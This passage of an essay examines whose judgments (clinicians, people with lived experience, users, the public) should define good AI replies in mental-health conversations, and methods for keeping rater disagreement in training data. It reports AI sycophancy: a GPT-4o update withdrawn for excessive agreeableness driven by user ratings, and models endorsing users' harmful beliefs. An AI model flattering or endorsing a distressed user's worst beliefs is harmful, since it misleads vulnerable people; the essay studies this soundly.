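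The disabled raters' explanations are better evidence that they know something others don't. When one comment claimed that a blind person can't have migraines triggered by light, a disabled rater pointed out that many legally blind people still have some vision. Anyone can check this, and clinicians or crowd raters can apply it once they know it. Such knowledge can go into a rubric, so people with lived experience may contribute more by writing criteria than by scoring hundreds of replies.

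*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reports similar knowledge from a survey of 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. About a fifth had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One respondent, the only person available to watch a husband with Alzheimer's disease, feared being hospitalized. Many clinicians know that patients have such fears, but a rubric that rewards every urgent referral takes no account of them.

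### Being believed

Jackman's worry about whose testimony psychiatrists believe concerns what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls *testimonial injustice*. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), she defines it as giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of a prejudice about the kind of person they are. Her main example is from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man on trial for rape, despite clear evidence of his innocence. The jury gets the facts wrong and also insults Robinson's capacity to know and tell the truth.

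Psychiatric patients are especially vulnerable to being disbelieved, because other people can treat their diagnosis as a reason to doubt them. Even a psychiatrist could have reason to hide his identity. In 1972, when the American Psychiatric Association still classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, John Fryer told its annual meeting that he was a gay psychiatrist. He wore a mask and disguised his voice to protect his career. The association voted to end the classification the following year.

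Fricker's definition requires prejudice, so not every discounted rating is an injustice. A developer may reasonably set aside the scores of a rater who contradicts herself from one hour to the next, whatever her diagnosis. But it would be prejudiced to assume from the start that people with psychosis can't judge a reply. Dawid and Skene's statistical model doesn't use information about who the raters are, but if most raters share a prejudice, it will discount the ratings of someone who doesn't share it.

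The argument is strongest when the question is about the rater's own experience. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) collected accounts from 180 people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm, partner violence, or substance misuse. The researchers turned each account into a short anonymous case description and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet respond to it. Later, 111 of the participants rated one model's responses to their own case. While 86.5% agreed with the actions the model suggested, only 70.6% thought its message would have made them feel understood. In the suicide and self-harm group, the figures were 86.1% and 63.9%.

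A clinician who checked only the suggested actions would have missed that gap. Some people who didn't feel understood found the responses generic or robotic, and no panel can correct them about that. But participants were guessing how they would have felt at the time, and about a case that many barely recognized. On average, they rated the accuracy of the case descriptions 3.16 on a five-point scale.

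People have less authority over how much danger they are in. Vowels, Vohra and colleagues also used participants' own ratings of the highest risk they had faced as the ground truth for severity. GPT-4's ratings matched them in 84% of cases and Claude's in 81%. The researchers defended this choice partly by arguing that clinicians' structured assessments predict suicide and similar outcomes only modestly well. But in one of their cases, a woman's partner isolates her, takes her earnings and attacks her more and more often, yet she doesn't believe her life is in immediate danger. She may be right, but a professional who has seen other relationships follow that course could believe everything she says about her life and still be more worried than she is.

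### A say for those who bear the consequences

The disability rights movement's best-known slogan is "Nothing about us without us". The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) put a version of it into international law by requiring governments to consult disabled people closely, and involve them actively, in decisions that concern them. This demand doesn't depend on disabled people being better judges than anyone else, just as tenants can claim a say in how a landlord renovates their building without knowing more about construction than the builders.

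Health researchers have adopted a similar principle, and in at least one field it changed what they measure. OMERACT, an international group that recommends what arthritis trials should record, invited patients to its 2002 conference. Rheumatologists already knew that their patients were tired, but fatigue wasn't in the standard set of outcomes for rheumatoid arthritis. The patients at the conference said that fatigue was among their worst problems, and the group later recommended that trials measure it.

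Chatbots seem to do the most harm to people who are already at greatest risk. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants whether an AI model had ever encouraged or normalized something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. At least one of these was reported by 67% of participants who had had active suicidal thoughts in the past year and 44% of those who had not, though both groups reported about the same benefits. Of the 21 people who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital that year, 19 reported at least one. These are people's own recollections, and the hospital group is tiny, but a bad standard for AI behavior would probably hurt these users first.

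People with a stake have a claim to help decide what counts as harm. Having a stake doesn't make any one person's scores accurate, and it doesn't oblige a developer to hire patients as raters if the patients would rather help write or approve the rubric. Other people have a stake too, including the parent who finds a farewell note. Someone who answers an advertisement for people with depression doesn't represent others with depression unless a patient group has chosen them. If they recovered ten years ago, they may have less at stake than someone using the chatbot now.

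### Comparisons with professionals

A developer choosing between clinicians and people with lived experience would want both groups to score the same AI replies on the same scale. Such studies seem to be very rare. Phutane and colleagues compared disabled people with non-disabled members of the public, Patton and colleagues used students, and Vowels, Vohra and colleagues had no clinician group. Two other studies come closer, but neither makes this comparison directly.

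Sim, Lee and Choo (2025), in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, studied 12 peer supporters and six mental health professionals in Singapore. Peer supporters are usually volunteers who offer emotional support and may draw on their own difficulties. Each peer supporter had a text conversation with a distressed client simulated by GPT-4o, and could use or ignore the system's suggested replies. The professionals later watched recordings of these conversations.

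They criticized peer supporters for often giving advice before understanding the problem, and criticized one for moving too quickly past a possible warning sign when the client talked about wanting to escape. Another peer supporter told the client, "I am just like you too", which one professional thought inappropriate because the client was so low. Sim and colleagues point out that talking about oneself can build solidarity in peer support, even when a counselor would call it a mistake. They also note that Singaporeans often value emotional restraint, whereas much professional training comes from Western traditions that encourage people to put feelings into words.

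The two groups did use identical scales to rate how natural and realistic the simulated client was. In five of 12 conversations, they agreed on whether the client seemed natural (kappa = −0.24). They saw the same conversations differently, but these ratings don't measure disagreement about what good support is. The groups also weren't cleanly separate, because peer support programs in Singapore don't always require lived experience and two of the professionals also volunteered as peer supporters. Because the client was a language model, there was no person in distress to ask which group was right.

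The disagreement was more direct when autistic adults asked for advice about social difficulties at work. Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *It's the only thing I can trust*, had 11 autistic participants put their own questions to a chatbot based on GPT-4 and to a person working with the researchers. The participants preferred the chatbot for its structured answers, earnest tone and convenience. The professional assessment was that the chatbot's advice could be misleading or harmful and often seemed to take a non-autistic point of view.

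Both judgments may be correct. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026), an analysis of posts by autistic users, describes people who use ChatGPT to translate between their own way of communicating and their colleagues', and who feel understood instead of defective afterward. People who are often misread at work have good reason to value that. But only a record of what happened when people followed the advice could show whether it helps with a manager.

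Lived experience didn't always make people more wary. Disabled raters were harsher on ableist comments than the general public, but autistic workers were more enthusiastic about the chatbot's advice than the professional side. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Yoo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reported similar enthusiasm among 17 people with experience of depression who tried a GPT-4o chatbot, in sharp contrast to the concerns experts had raised in earlier work. One plausible explanation is that an insult hurts immediately, while bad advice can feel helpful until someone acts on it. If so, developers should rely more on lived experience when judging stigma and tone, and more on professionals when judging delayed effects. The studies are small and their tasks differ, so this is only a reasonable guess.

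People with lived experience want more than comfort. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rate the importance of seven qualities in an AI model's emotional support. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations came first, at 4.46 out of 5, and respectful pushback scored 4.21. Emotional warmth came last, though it still scored 3.99.

### Who can speak for a condition

People with the same condition often disagree. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested how six AI models' advice changes when a user mentions being autistic. The researchers wrote dilemmas with two options, such as whether to go on a date arranged by friends or stay at home, and collected 345,000 responses. When the user mentioned autism, the models more often recommended avoiding social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance. Some of the 11 autistic people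 the researchers interviewed found this cautious advice affirming. Others found it infantilizing and worried that it would keep vulnerable people from having the social lives they need.

Disagreement among autistic raters hardly disqualifies them, since clinicians disagree too. But it means that one autistic person on a panel won't provide "the autistic view". It also makes broad categories such as "disabled raters" suspect. The disabled participants in the study by Phutane and colleagues included people with ADHD, cerebral palsy and blindness, and a blind person may know no more about autism than anyone else.

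A more serious difficulty is that the people who rate replies are seldom in crisis. Researchers have good ethical reasons for this. Vowels, Vohra and colleagues excluded anyone currently at risk, and Yoo and colleagues used set scenarios so that participants wouldn't have to bring up distressing memories. But the resulting standard leaves out the views of people who died, and those well enough to take part may want something different from what they wanted at their worst.

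Varadarajan and colleagues give some idea of the difference by having participants rank six possible replies to a user who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Three replies offered crisis resources or a handoff to a person, and the other three kept the conversation going or adapted to the user. Each score is the average rank of the engagement replies minus the average rank of the resource replies. Scores range from −3 to +3, and a positive score means a preference for resources or a handoff.

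| Participants | Preference for resources or a handoff |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Any suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more markers of risk | +0.07 |

The people at highest risk were, on average, evenly split between the two approaches. A panel of people with milder problems would therefore favor the crisis reply more strongly than the people most likely to receive it would. Individuals also differed sharply, with 22% of participants ranking an immediate connection to a human first and 25% ranking it last. The most popular reply overall combined parts of the crisis reply and the listening reply by acknowledging the user first and then giving standard crisis resources.

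Preferences still don't show which reply works. In the same survey, participants whose AI model had suggested professional or crisis support were not detectably more likely to have contacted a professional afterward. Those whose model had suggested a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. People who already had such a person may have been more likely to get that suggestion, so the suggestion may not be the cause. But the finding gives some support to the listening reply's last question, which asks whether there is one person the user could stand to tell.

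Some groups also endorse practices that harm their members. In certain online forums, people with eating disorders treat starvation as an achievement and swap tips for hiding it. A rater from such a forum might give the top score to a reply that helps someone go without food. She knows a great deal about the illness, has a stake in the decision, and may describe her experience truthfully. These are reasons to give her a say, but they don't oblige a developer to adopt her score.

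Somebody then has to decide which views to exclude, and the psychiatric profession's record on homosexuality is a reason for caution. Exclusion is easiest to defend when a view promotes physical harm. Starvation damages the heart whatever the forum's members think of it, so a developer can point to evidence. The case for excluding people in the Hearing Voices movement is much weaker. Many of them regard their voices as meaningful experiences, not merely symptoms, and that unorthodox view can be part of living safely with voices.

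Finally, many clinicians have been patients themselves. Marsha Linehan, who created dialectical behavior therapy for people at high risk of suicide, revealed in 2011 that she had spent more than two years in a psychiatric hospital as a teenager. A panel with several such members might notice much of what other clinicians miss, but it would not fully replace patients. A psychiatrist who has had depression may know nothing firsthand about psychosis, and one who fears for her reputation may keep quiet about the experience that would help. Developers could ask every rater, in confidence, about both training and personal history. They could then check whether clinicians who have been ill score replies more like their colleagues or like other patients.

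## The case for users and the general public

Most people who tell a chatbot about a bad night are not clinicians, and many have no diagnosis. There are two arguments for counting their judgments. The argument from autonomy is that users are the best judges of what helps them. The argument from legitimacy is that a company needs some form of public consent for the rules of a system that over a billion people use.

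John Stuart Mill made the autonomy argument in *On Liberty* (1859), writing that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. A version of this argument is accepted in medicine, where a competent adult may refuse treatment that a doctor thinks necessary. The sleepless user in the earlier example knows which kind of reply would make them close the chat, and what it was like when the police came.

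Mill made exceptions for children and for people who can't look after themselves, and mental illness makes it hard to say where the second exception ends. Depression can distort the judgment this argument relies on, as it may have when the user wrote that everyone would be fine without them. Psychiatry partly addresses this problem with advance directives, in which patients state while well how they want to be treated when ill. A chatbot could likewise let people choose, while calm, whether to receive hotline numbers when they're distressed.

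The legitimacy argument doesn't depend on users being right, and it also covers people who never use a chatbot but live with those who do. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, considers public input into generative AI's behavior crucial because the technology will shape how people work and communicate. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* concedes that a small number of developers mostly set the values that guide AI behavior, and that the public has little opportunity to weigh in.

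These arguments can lead to opposite rules. Under the autonomy argument, the sleepless user could turn off hotline numbers, while a public vote might well require them in every such conversation. The autonomy argument also gives no special authority to crowd raters, because a rater who prefers the listening reply is guessing what would help someone else, as a clinician does, but with less training.

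### Collecting preferences from more people

Developers have mostly learned what people like by showing them several replies and asking which is best. Even a large set of these comparisons can come from a small number of people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that one widely used dataset from Anthropic has 169,352 comparisons by only 115 raters.

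For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described their values and then held up to six conversations each on subjects they chose, some of them personal or controversial. Up to four AI models answered the opening message of each conversation. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the model they had rated highest. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models. This design suits the autonomy argument better than most because participants judged answers to their own messages.

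No model came close to satisfying everyone. In the US sample, the most popular model would be a participant's first choice among four only 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. If users are the best judges of what helps them, this is a reason to let people adjust the model they use rather than train one model on everybody's average preferences. The researchers also let random panels of 10 to 100 people choose a model for everyone. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that suited the wider population badly, and panels from a single demographic group tended to choose worse for people outside it.

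Participants also gave lower scores to answers containing phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and even lower scores to refusals. These raters might mark down the crisis reply for telling the user that an AI program wrote it, which the psychiatrists' rubric rewards. Kirk and colleagues warn that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests, as when participants want humanlike models despite evidence of harm. But style and refusals together explained only about 6% of the variation in scores.

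Adding raters doesn't help if all the replies they see are alike. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, religious users have no way to express their preference.

The researchers had YouGov survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four replies to each of 20 everyday requests, such as travel advice or help with writing. The researchers had picked three of the replies to express different values, and the fourth was a model's default answer. People's choices varied widely within every country, but the English replies of 21 AI models leaned so consistently toward secular values and self-expression that they matched the preferences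 of only 41% of participants.

On average, only 15% of sets of four replies generated in the usual way included one with traditional values. Asking a model to write four replies that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. Raters explained 44% of their choices in writing, and 2,582 of the prompts have judgments from at least ten people each.

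The same thing could easily happen in mental health, though the survey wasn't about that. Whoever generates the options makes part of the decision before anyone rates them. If a developer shows raters four replies to the sleepless user and all four include a hotline number, no number of comparisons will reveal whether people prefer the listening reply.

### Asking the public about the rules

Preference ratings seem a poor way to obtain consent, because people who choose between two replies may not know what rule their choices will support. Some developers have therefore asked the public about the rules themselves. Anthropic trains its models partly on a *constitution*, a written list of principles for choosing between replies. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that such a document makes a model's values much easier for the public to understand and debate than crowd raters' choices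 do.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to help write a constitution for an AI model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes a sample that was representative by age, gender, income and region. It left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, and the recruitment company's tools couldn't balance it by race. Participants voted on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and after 30 votes they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates and statements that were irrelevant, offensive or impossible to understand.

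Software sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, and the researchers selected statements by their support in both groups rather than by total votes. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. For example, if one group is twice as large as the other, a statement supported by 95% of the large group and 60% of the small group has 83% support overall but scores 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. A statement with 80% support in both groups scores 0.64. The cutoff turned out to be 0.723, equivalent to about 85% agreement in each group.

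About half the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and its principles more often described good behavior than prohibited bad behavior. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, including disability, and did about as well on math and language tasks. Human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless the two models were.

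The public's model was an experiment, but the research affected a released product. Anthropic's March 2024 model card for Claude 3 reports that the company added a principle on respect for disability rights drawn from this research.

Agreement on general principles leaves the hardest decisions open. The public's constitution favors both the friendliest response and the most objective one, and Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve any conflicts between principles. Neither principle determines whether the model should give a hotline number to someone who has just refused to call a hotline.

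The process also protects some minorities better than others. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' scores helps a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. About one in twenty American adults has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so a typical sample of 1,002 would include about 50 such people, probably spread across both groups. If all of them rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score about 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and easily pass.

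OpenAI asked for public input on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Spec, each person ranked four possible replies to between five and 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer is open to dispute, and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training on human preference data probably influenced how it read the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec, which would make it weaker evidence of public support for the document.

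Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. Researchers and an automated system turned them into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI said the adopted changes would appear in the next release of the Spec. In one conversation, a researcher realized that participants would want the model to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated system had missed.

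OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views, and it acknowledges that a heavily automated process may not be legitimate enough. Rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy were also less likely to change. The process was closer to consultation than to consent, because OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and made the final decision. Consultation can still improve a rule, and OpenAI published the data so that others can check its conclusions.

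The same participants had also written criteria for good replies and rated how much each one mattered. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned these into rubrics for 986 prompts, which suggests that the public can help write standards as well as vote on them. When comparing new replies, individual raters preferred the one with the higher rubric score a little over 60% of the time. The rubrics matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs, so they predict the crowd's preferences better than an individual's. The researchers say that the condensed rubrics, with at most four criteria per prompt, often reflect the dominant views.

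### Support that feels helpful

The main criticism of relying on users is that a reply can feel supportive and still do harm. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively agreeable. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt something was slightly off.

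Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied how this can happen in emotional support. They divided support into *soothing*, which comforts the user; *reframing*, which offers another way to see the situation; and *endorsing*, which agrees with the user's account of what happened or who is to blame. Suppose someone writes that their sister canceled dinner because she has never cared about them. A soothing reply would say that this must hurt, a reframing reply might ask whether the sister has been under strain, and an endorsing reply would agree that she doesn't care.

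The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two automated judges scored the replies. The table shows how each role changed the scores compared with no special instructions, in standard deviations.

| Role | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
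|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Playing either a friend or a therapist made the model more comforting, but it was more likely to agree with the user's account as a friend and more likely to question it as a therapist. Most of the extra agreement was in measured language, without the heightened emotion that might alert a reader.

Chi and colleagues recruited 94 American adults online to find out whether ordinary people notice the behaviors in the replies. Each participant read one post and its three replies, marked which behaviors were present, and rated how helpful and desirable each reply was. About three people rated each reply. Two raters with clinical training, from a university counseling program, separately marked 60 of the same replies.

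The lay majority found 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both trained raters had marked, or 60%. When both trained raters had marked endorsement as absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time, so its main error was missing endorsement. Lay raters found the three versions about equally helpful on a scale from 0 to 4, with averages of 2.73 for no instructions, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. Those averages alone would give a developer no reason to prefer one version, even though the friend was more likely to confirm someone's worst interpretation of a quarrel.

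This is a serious problem for anyone who treats users' ratings as a complete measure of safety, but the evidence is thin. With only 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate for endorsement runs from 42% to 75%. Lay raters found 67% of the agreed cases of reframing, so the study can't show that endorsement is much harder to detect than reframing. Trained raters also had trouble agreeing on endorsement, with a kappa of only 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing. The average lay score matched the average trained score about as well, at 0.41, though averaging tends to raise agreement.

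Chi and colleagues acknowledge that endorsing a user's belief isn't always a mistake. The sleepless user believes that calling a hotline went badly last time and that everyone would be fine without them. Agreeing with the first belief may be honest and help build trust, while agreeing with the second could be deadly, yet both add equally to a count of endorsements. The study didn't follow what happened to anyone afterward, so the equal helpfulness ratings could mean either that lay raters missed a danger or that the replies were about equally helpful.

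Despite the paper's title, the lay raters were judging replies to strangers' posts, not seeking help themselves. The study therefore challenges the common practice of using crowd raters in place of users, but it leaves the autonomy argument largely untested. The person who wrote the post might have spotted the endorsement at once, or might have been even less likely to notice it because they already believed what the reply confirmed.

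### When experts choose between two replies

Some of the weakness may come from asking people, lay or expert, to choose between replies. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians, who compared medical answers without knowing which AI model had written them. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. All the raters were professionals, so the results don't show whether lay people judge worse.

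The researchers looked closely at 5,168 of these comparisons to see whether clinicians had chosen the answer they themselves scored as safer.

| Clinician's own score for the chosen answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than the rejected answer | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Equal to the rejected answer | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Higher than the rejected answer | 54.0% | 61.0% |

Elhassan and colleagues combine the first two rows and report that the preferred answer scored no higher for harmlessness in 46% of choices and no higher for accuracy in 39%. They conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. But most of those choices were ties, and a clinician who thinks two answers are equally safe has to choose on other grounds. Clinicians very rarely preferred an answer they had scored as more dangerous. The study also found that length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more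 of their choices than harmlessness and accuracy did. The researchers call these surface features, but a patient who can't follow an answer, or gets an incomplete one, may be less safe.

The stronger objection to comparisons is that they record only which answer was better, even when both are dangerous. The model that clinicians preferred most received a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the next most preferred. The models didn't all answer the same questions, so the gap doesn't prove that one is safer. But a developer who had collected only preferences would not have seen either failure rate, and asking users instead of clinicians wouldn't fix that. Any group of raters needs a way to say that neither answer is acceptable.

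### What happens after the conversation

Users still have one advantage over every outside rater, because they know why they left a conversation and what they did next. A psychiatrist can predict that a cold reply will make people close the chat, and a crowd rater can imagine closing it, but only the user knows whether the reply made them stop typing and whether they then called a friend or lay awake until morning. The developer can see at most that the messages ended.

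Researchers rarely collect this information, even in general medicine. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies. AI replies scored higher than physicians' for empathy in five of six direct comparisons. None of the studies was a randomized trial, and none directly measured long-term trust. Higher empathy scores may mean patients will be more willing to ask for help later, but these studies can't show that.

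What users do next is also hard to interpret. Someone who keeps talking to a chatbot may be getting closer to telling a person about their plan, or may be using the chatbot to avoid telling anyone. The length of a conversation is therefore a poor measure of its benefit, but a developer that earns money from longer use has an incentive to treat it as one. A thumbs-up given right after a reply is also a poor measure, because it records how the reply felt before the user acted on it.

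A week after a conversation, a developer could ask users who consent whether they contacted anyone, whether the reply influenced them, and whether they would want the same reply again. The people who were worst off would probably be the least likely to answer, and some might have died. The answers would still provide evidence that neither the two trained raters nor the 94 lay raters could. The case for overruling users who liked an agreeable reply would be much stronger if people whose chatbot had agreed with their account of a quarrel were more often still estranged a week later than similar people whose chatbot had questioned it.

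## The case for keeping disagreement in the data

Clinicians, people with lived experience and ordinary users all have some claim to be heard, and a developer can collect ratings from all of them. Developers usually then combine the ratings into a single label, so the disagreement never reaches the model. Some researchers think developers should skip or at least postpone this step, because it discards information about how the raters split.

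Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, came to this view while asking people to label how the medical terms in a sentence relate to each other. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, which doctors use in scans, to a disease in patients with severe kidney failure. Some raters labeled the relation "cause" and others "side effect", and both readings seem reasonable. Aroyo and Welty concluded that researchers can learn something about the item, the categories or the rater from a disagreement. A majority label wouldn't show why raters split over the crisis reply. Its wording might be ambiguous, the rule might not specify whether a hotline the user has already refused counts as help, the raters might want different things from a chatbot, or one of them might not have been paying attention.

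They also distrust the usual remedy of writing more detailed guidelines. These raise agreement, but in their view this amounts to "perfuming the agreement scores", because raters have to make choices they don't believe in. The complaint is fair for a descriptive project but much weaker for a prescriptive one, where raters' own opinions aren't supposed to count.

Aroyo and Welty go further and claim that, outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative and closely tied to agreement. The case for keeping disagreement doesn't depend on this claim, and accepting it would be a mistake in a sensitive domain. Starvation can damage the heart even if every member of a forum that admires it agrees that it is harmless.

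The name *perspectivism* comes from *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021). In the weak version, a project gathers many views and then reduces them to one label by a vote or a discussion, such as a Delphi process among clinicians. In the strong version, the project keeps every label through training and testing. Basile and colleagues want this in medicine as well as in obviously subjective fields, and cite kappas of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides and 0.29 for detecting restricted blood flow from brain recordings. Those figures show that a single label can hide a lot of doubt in a field people think of as objective, but they don't establish whether the disagreements are errors or legitimate differences in judgment.

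In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) distinguishes plausible differences between labels, which she calls *human label variation*, from errors such as slips of attention. She prefers "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views can't all be right. In a review of research published between 2020 and 2025 at seven leading conferences, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) describe a "consensus trap" in which projects still treat human disagreement as technical noise.

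### Publishing every rating

The first step is to keep the individual ratings and release them. Plank asks projects to do this even if they can manage it for only a small part of their data. Plank also asks them to describe how they collected the labels and, where they can do so responsibly, to share information about the raters. Basile and colleagues would also let raters answer that none of the labels fit, and would record how confident the raters were. Keeping the ratings takes little extra work, because a developer who takes a majority vote already has them.

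Suppose ten people judge whether the crisis reply is acceptable. Six accept it. The other four, the only ones who have been suicidal, reject it because it offers the hotline again. The same ten people then judge a different reply, which suggests a breathing exercise. Six accept that one too, but two of those six have been suicidal.

| What the developer keeps | Crisis reply | Breathing reply |
|---|---|---|
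| Majority label | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Soft label | 60% accept, 40% reject | 60% accept, 40% reject |
| Group-level labels: lived experience | 0 of 4 accept | 2 of 4 accept |
| Group-level labels: everyone else | 6 of 6 accept | 4 of 6 accept |

The majority label hides the disagreement over both replies. The soft label shows that people disagreed, but it makes the two disagreements look identical. Only the group-level labels show that the first split follows lived experience and the second mostly doesn't. But they don't identify individuals, so a developer couldn't tell whether the two people with lived experience who disliked the breathing exercise dislike every reply of that kind.

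A soft label also depends on whom the developer hired. If the panel had included two people with lived experience and eight without, and each group had voted as before, the crisis reply would have had 80% support. Anyone who wants to recalculate the figure for a different mix of people needs the individual ratings, not just the 60%.

### Training on a soft label

A model that learns from labels usually does so by reducing a number called the *loss*, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the label it was supposed to predict. The standard version is the cross-entropy loss. Let p be the model's estimate of the chance that a rater accepts the crisis reply. With the soft label, the loss is

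−(0.6 × ln p + 0.4 × ln(1 − p)).

With the majority label, the weights become 1 and 0, and only −ln p remains.

| Model's estimate (p) | Loss, majority label | Loss, soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

Under the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain that the reply is acceptable. Under the soft label, the loss is lowest when the model assigns that a probability of 0.6, and it is higher near certainty than at 0.5. Developers can often train on the soft label without modifying existing software. They include the reply in the training data ten times, labeled acceptable six times and unacceptable four times, which gives the same average loss.

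Researchers had shown by 2019 that an image classifier becomes more robust if it learns from the spread of about 51 people's labels per picture. More recently, *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) tested the approach on text, using 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli trained the same language model on majority labels and on soft labels, which preserve the spread of judgments. Kohli also tried *label smoothing*, a substitute that needs no extra annotation and makes every training label less certain by the same small amount.

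Soft labels hardly changed accuracy against the majority label (77.8% compared with 76.9%), and the difference could be chance. But they made the model's uncertainty a better match for the raters' disagreement, raising the correlation between the two from 0.49 to 0.64. No amount of smoothing raised it above 0.49, because smoothing treats obvious and contested cases as equally doubtful.

Developers would have little reason to pay for soft labels if they cared only about how often a classifier matches the majority, but good reason if they wanted it to flag doubtful replies for a person to check. However, this evidence comes from sentence pairs, which are very different from replies about suicide. Kohli also ran a test on a content safety dataset, but it was exploratory and concerned how many raters a project needs.

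### Predicting each rater separately

Soft labels still merge the raters. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) kept them apart by training one model with a separate output for each person. The model's shared layers turn a post into numbers, and a small final layer for each rater turns those numbers into that rater's probable label. The training loss counts only the labels people gave, so nobody has to rate every post. The trained model predicts a label from every rater, including those who never saw the post, and a developer can take a vote among the predictions, report the split or look at one person's predictions.

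One reason to predict each rater's labels separately is that majority votes can be inconsistent even when every rater is consistent. For example, most of the people who rate one reply may object to hotline numbers, while most of those who rate a nearly identical reply don't. The majority labels then contradict each other, and the model is trained on both. Separate predictions avoid this problem because each person's labels still follow that person's own standard.

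The gains were modest. One test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labeled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The new method predicted the majority label better than a model trained on majority labels, with an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, of 59.5 compared with 57.3. Training took 22.3 minutes instead of 20.5. On six emotions in Reddit posts, the method did better on two and worse on four, with largely overlapping ranges. Some of the 82 raters had labeled very few posts, and when the researchers kept only the 53 busiest, the method did better on four of the six. The clearer benefit was again in showing where raters disagree, since disagreement among the labels predicted for each rater tracked real disagreement more closely than the usual measures of a model's confidence did.

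Plank complained in 2022 that most papers on learning from disagreement judged their methods by how well they predicted the majority, which is an odd test for such methods. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) compromises between one model per rater and one label for everyone by grouping raters who tend to label alike and modeling each group. This did better than either majority labels or separate models for each rater, and needed less computation than separate models. The groups don't have to match any category on a recruitment form, so a psychiatrist and a former patient who share a standard could be in the same group.

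### Choosing a jury

A developer with predictions for every rater still needs to decide whose predictions to use. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, made that decision explicit. Their system works in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict how each person in the dataset would score any comment, using the text, that person's earlier ratings and the groups they belong to.
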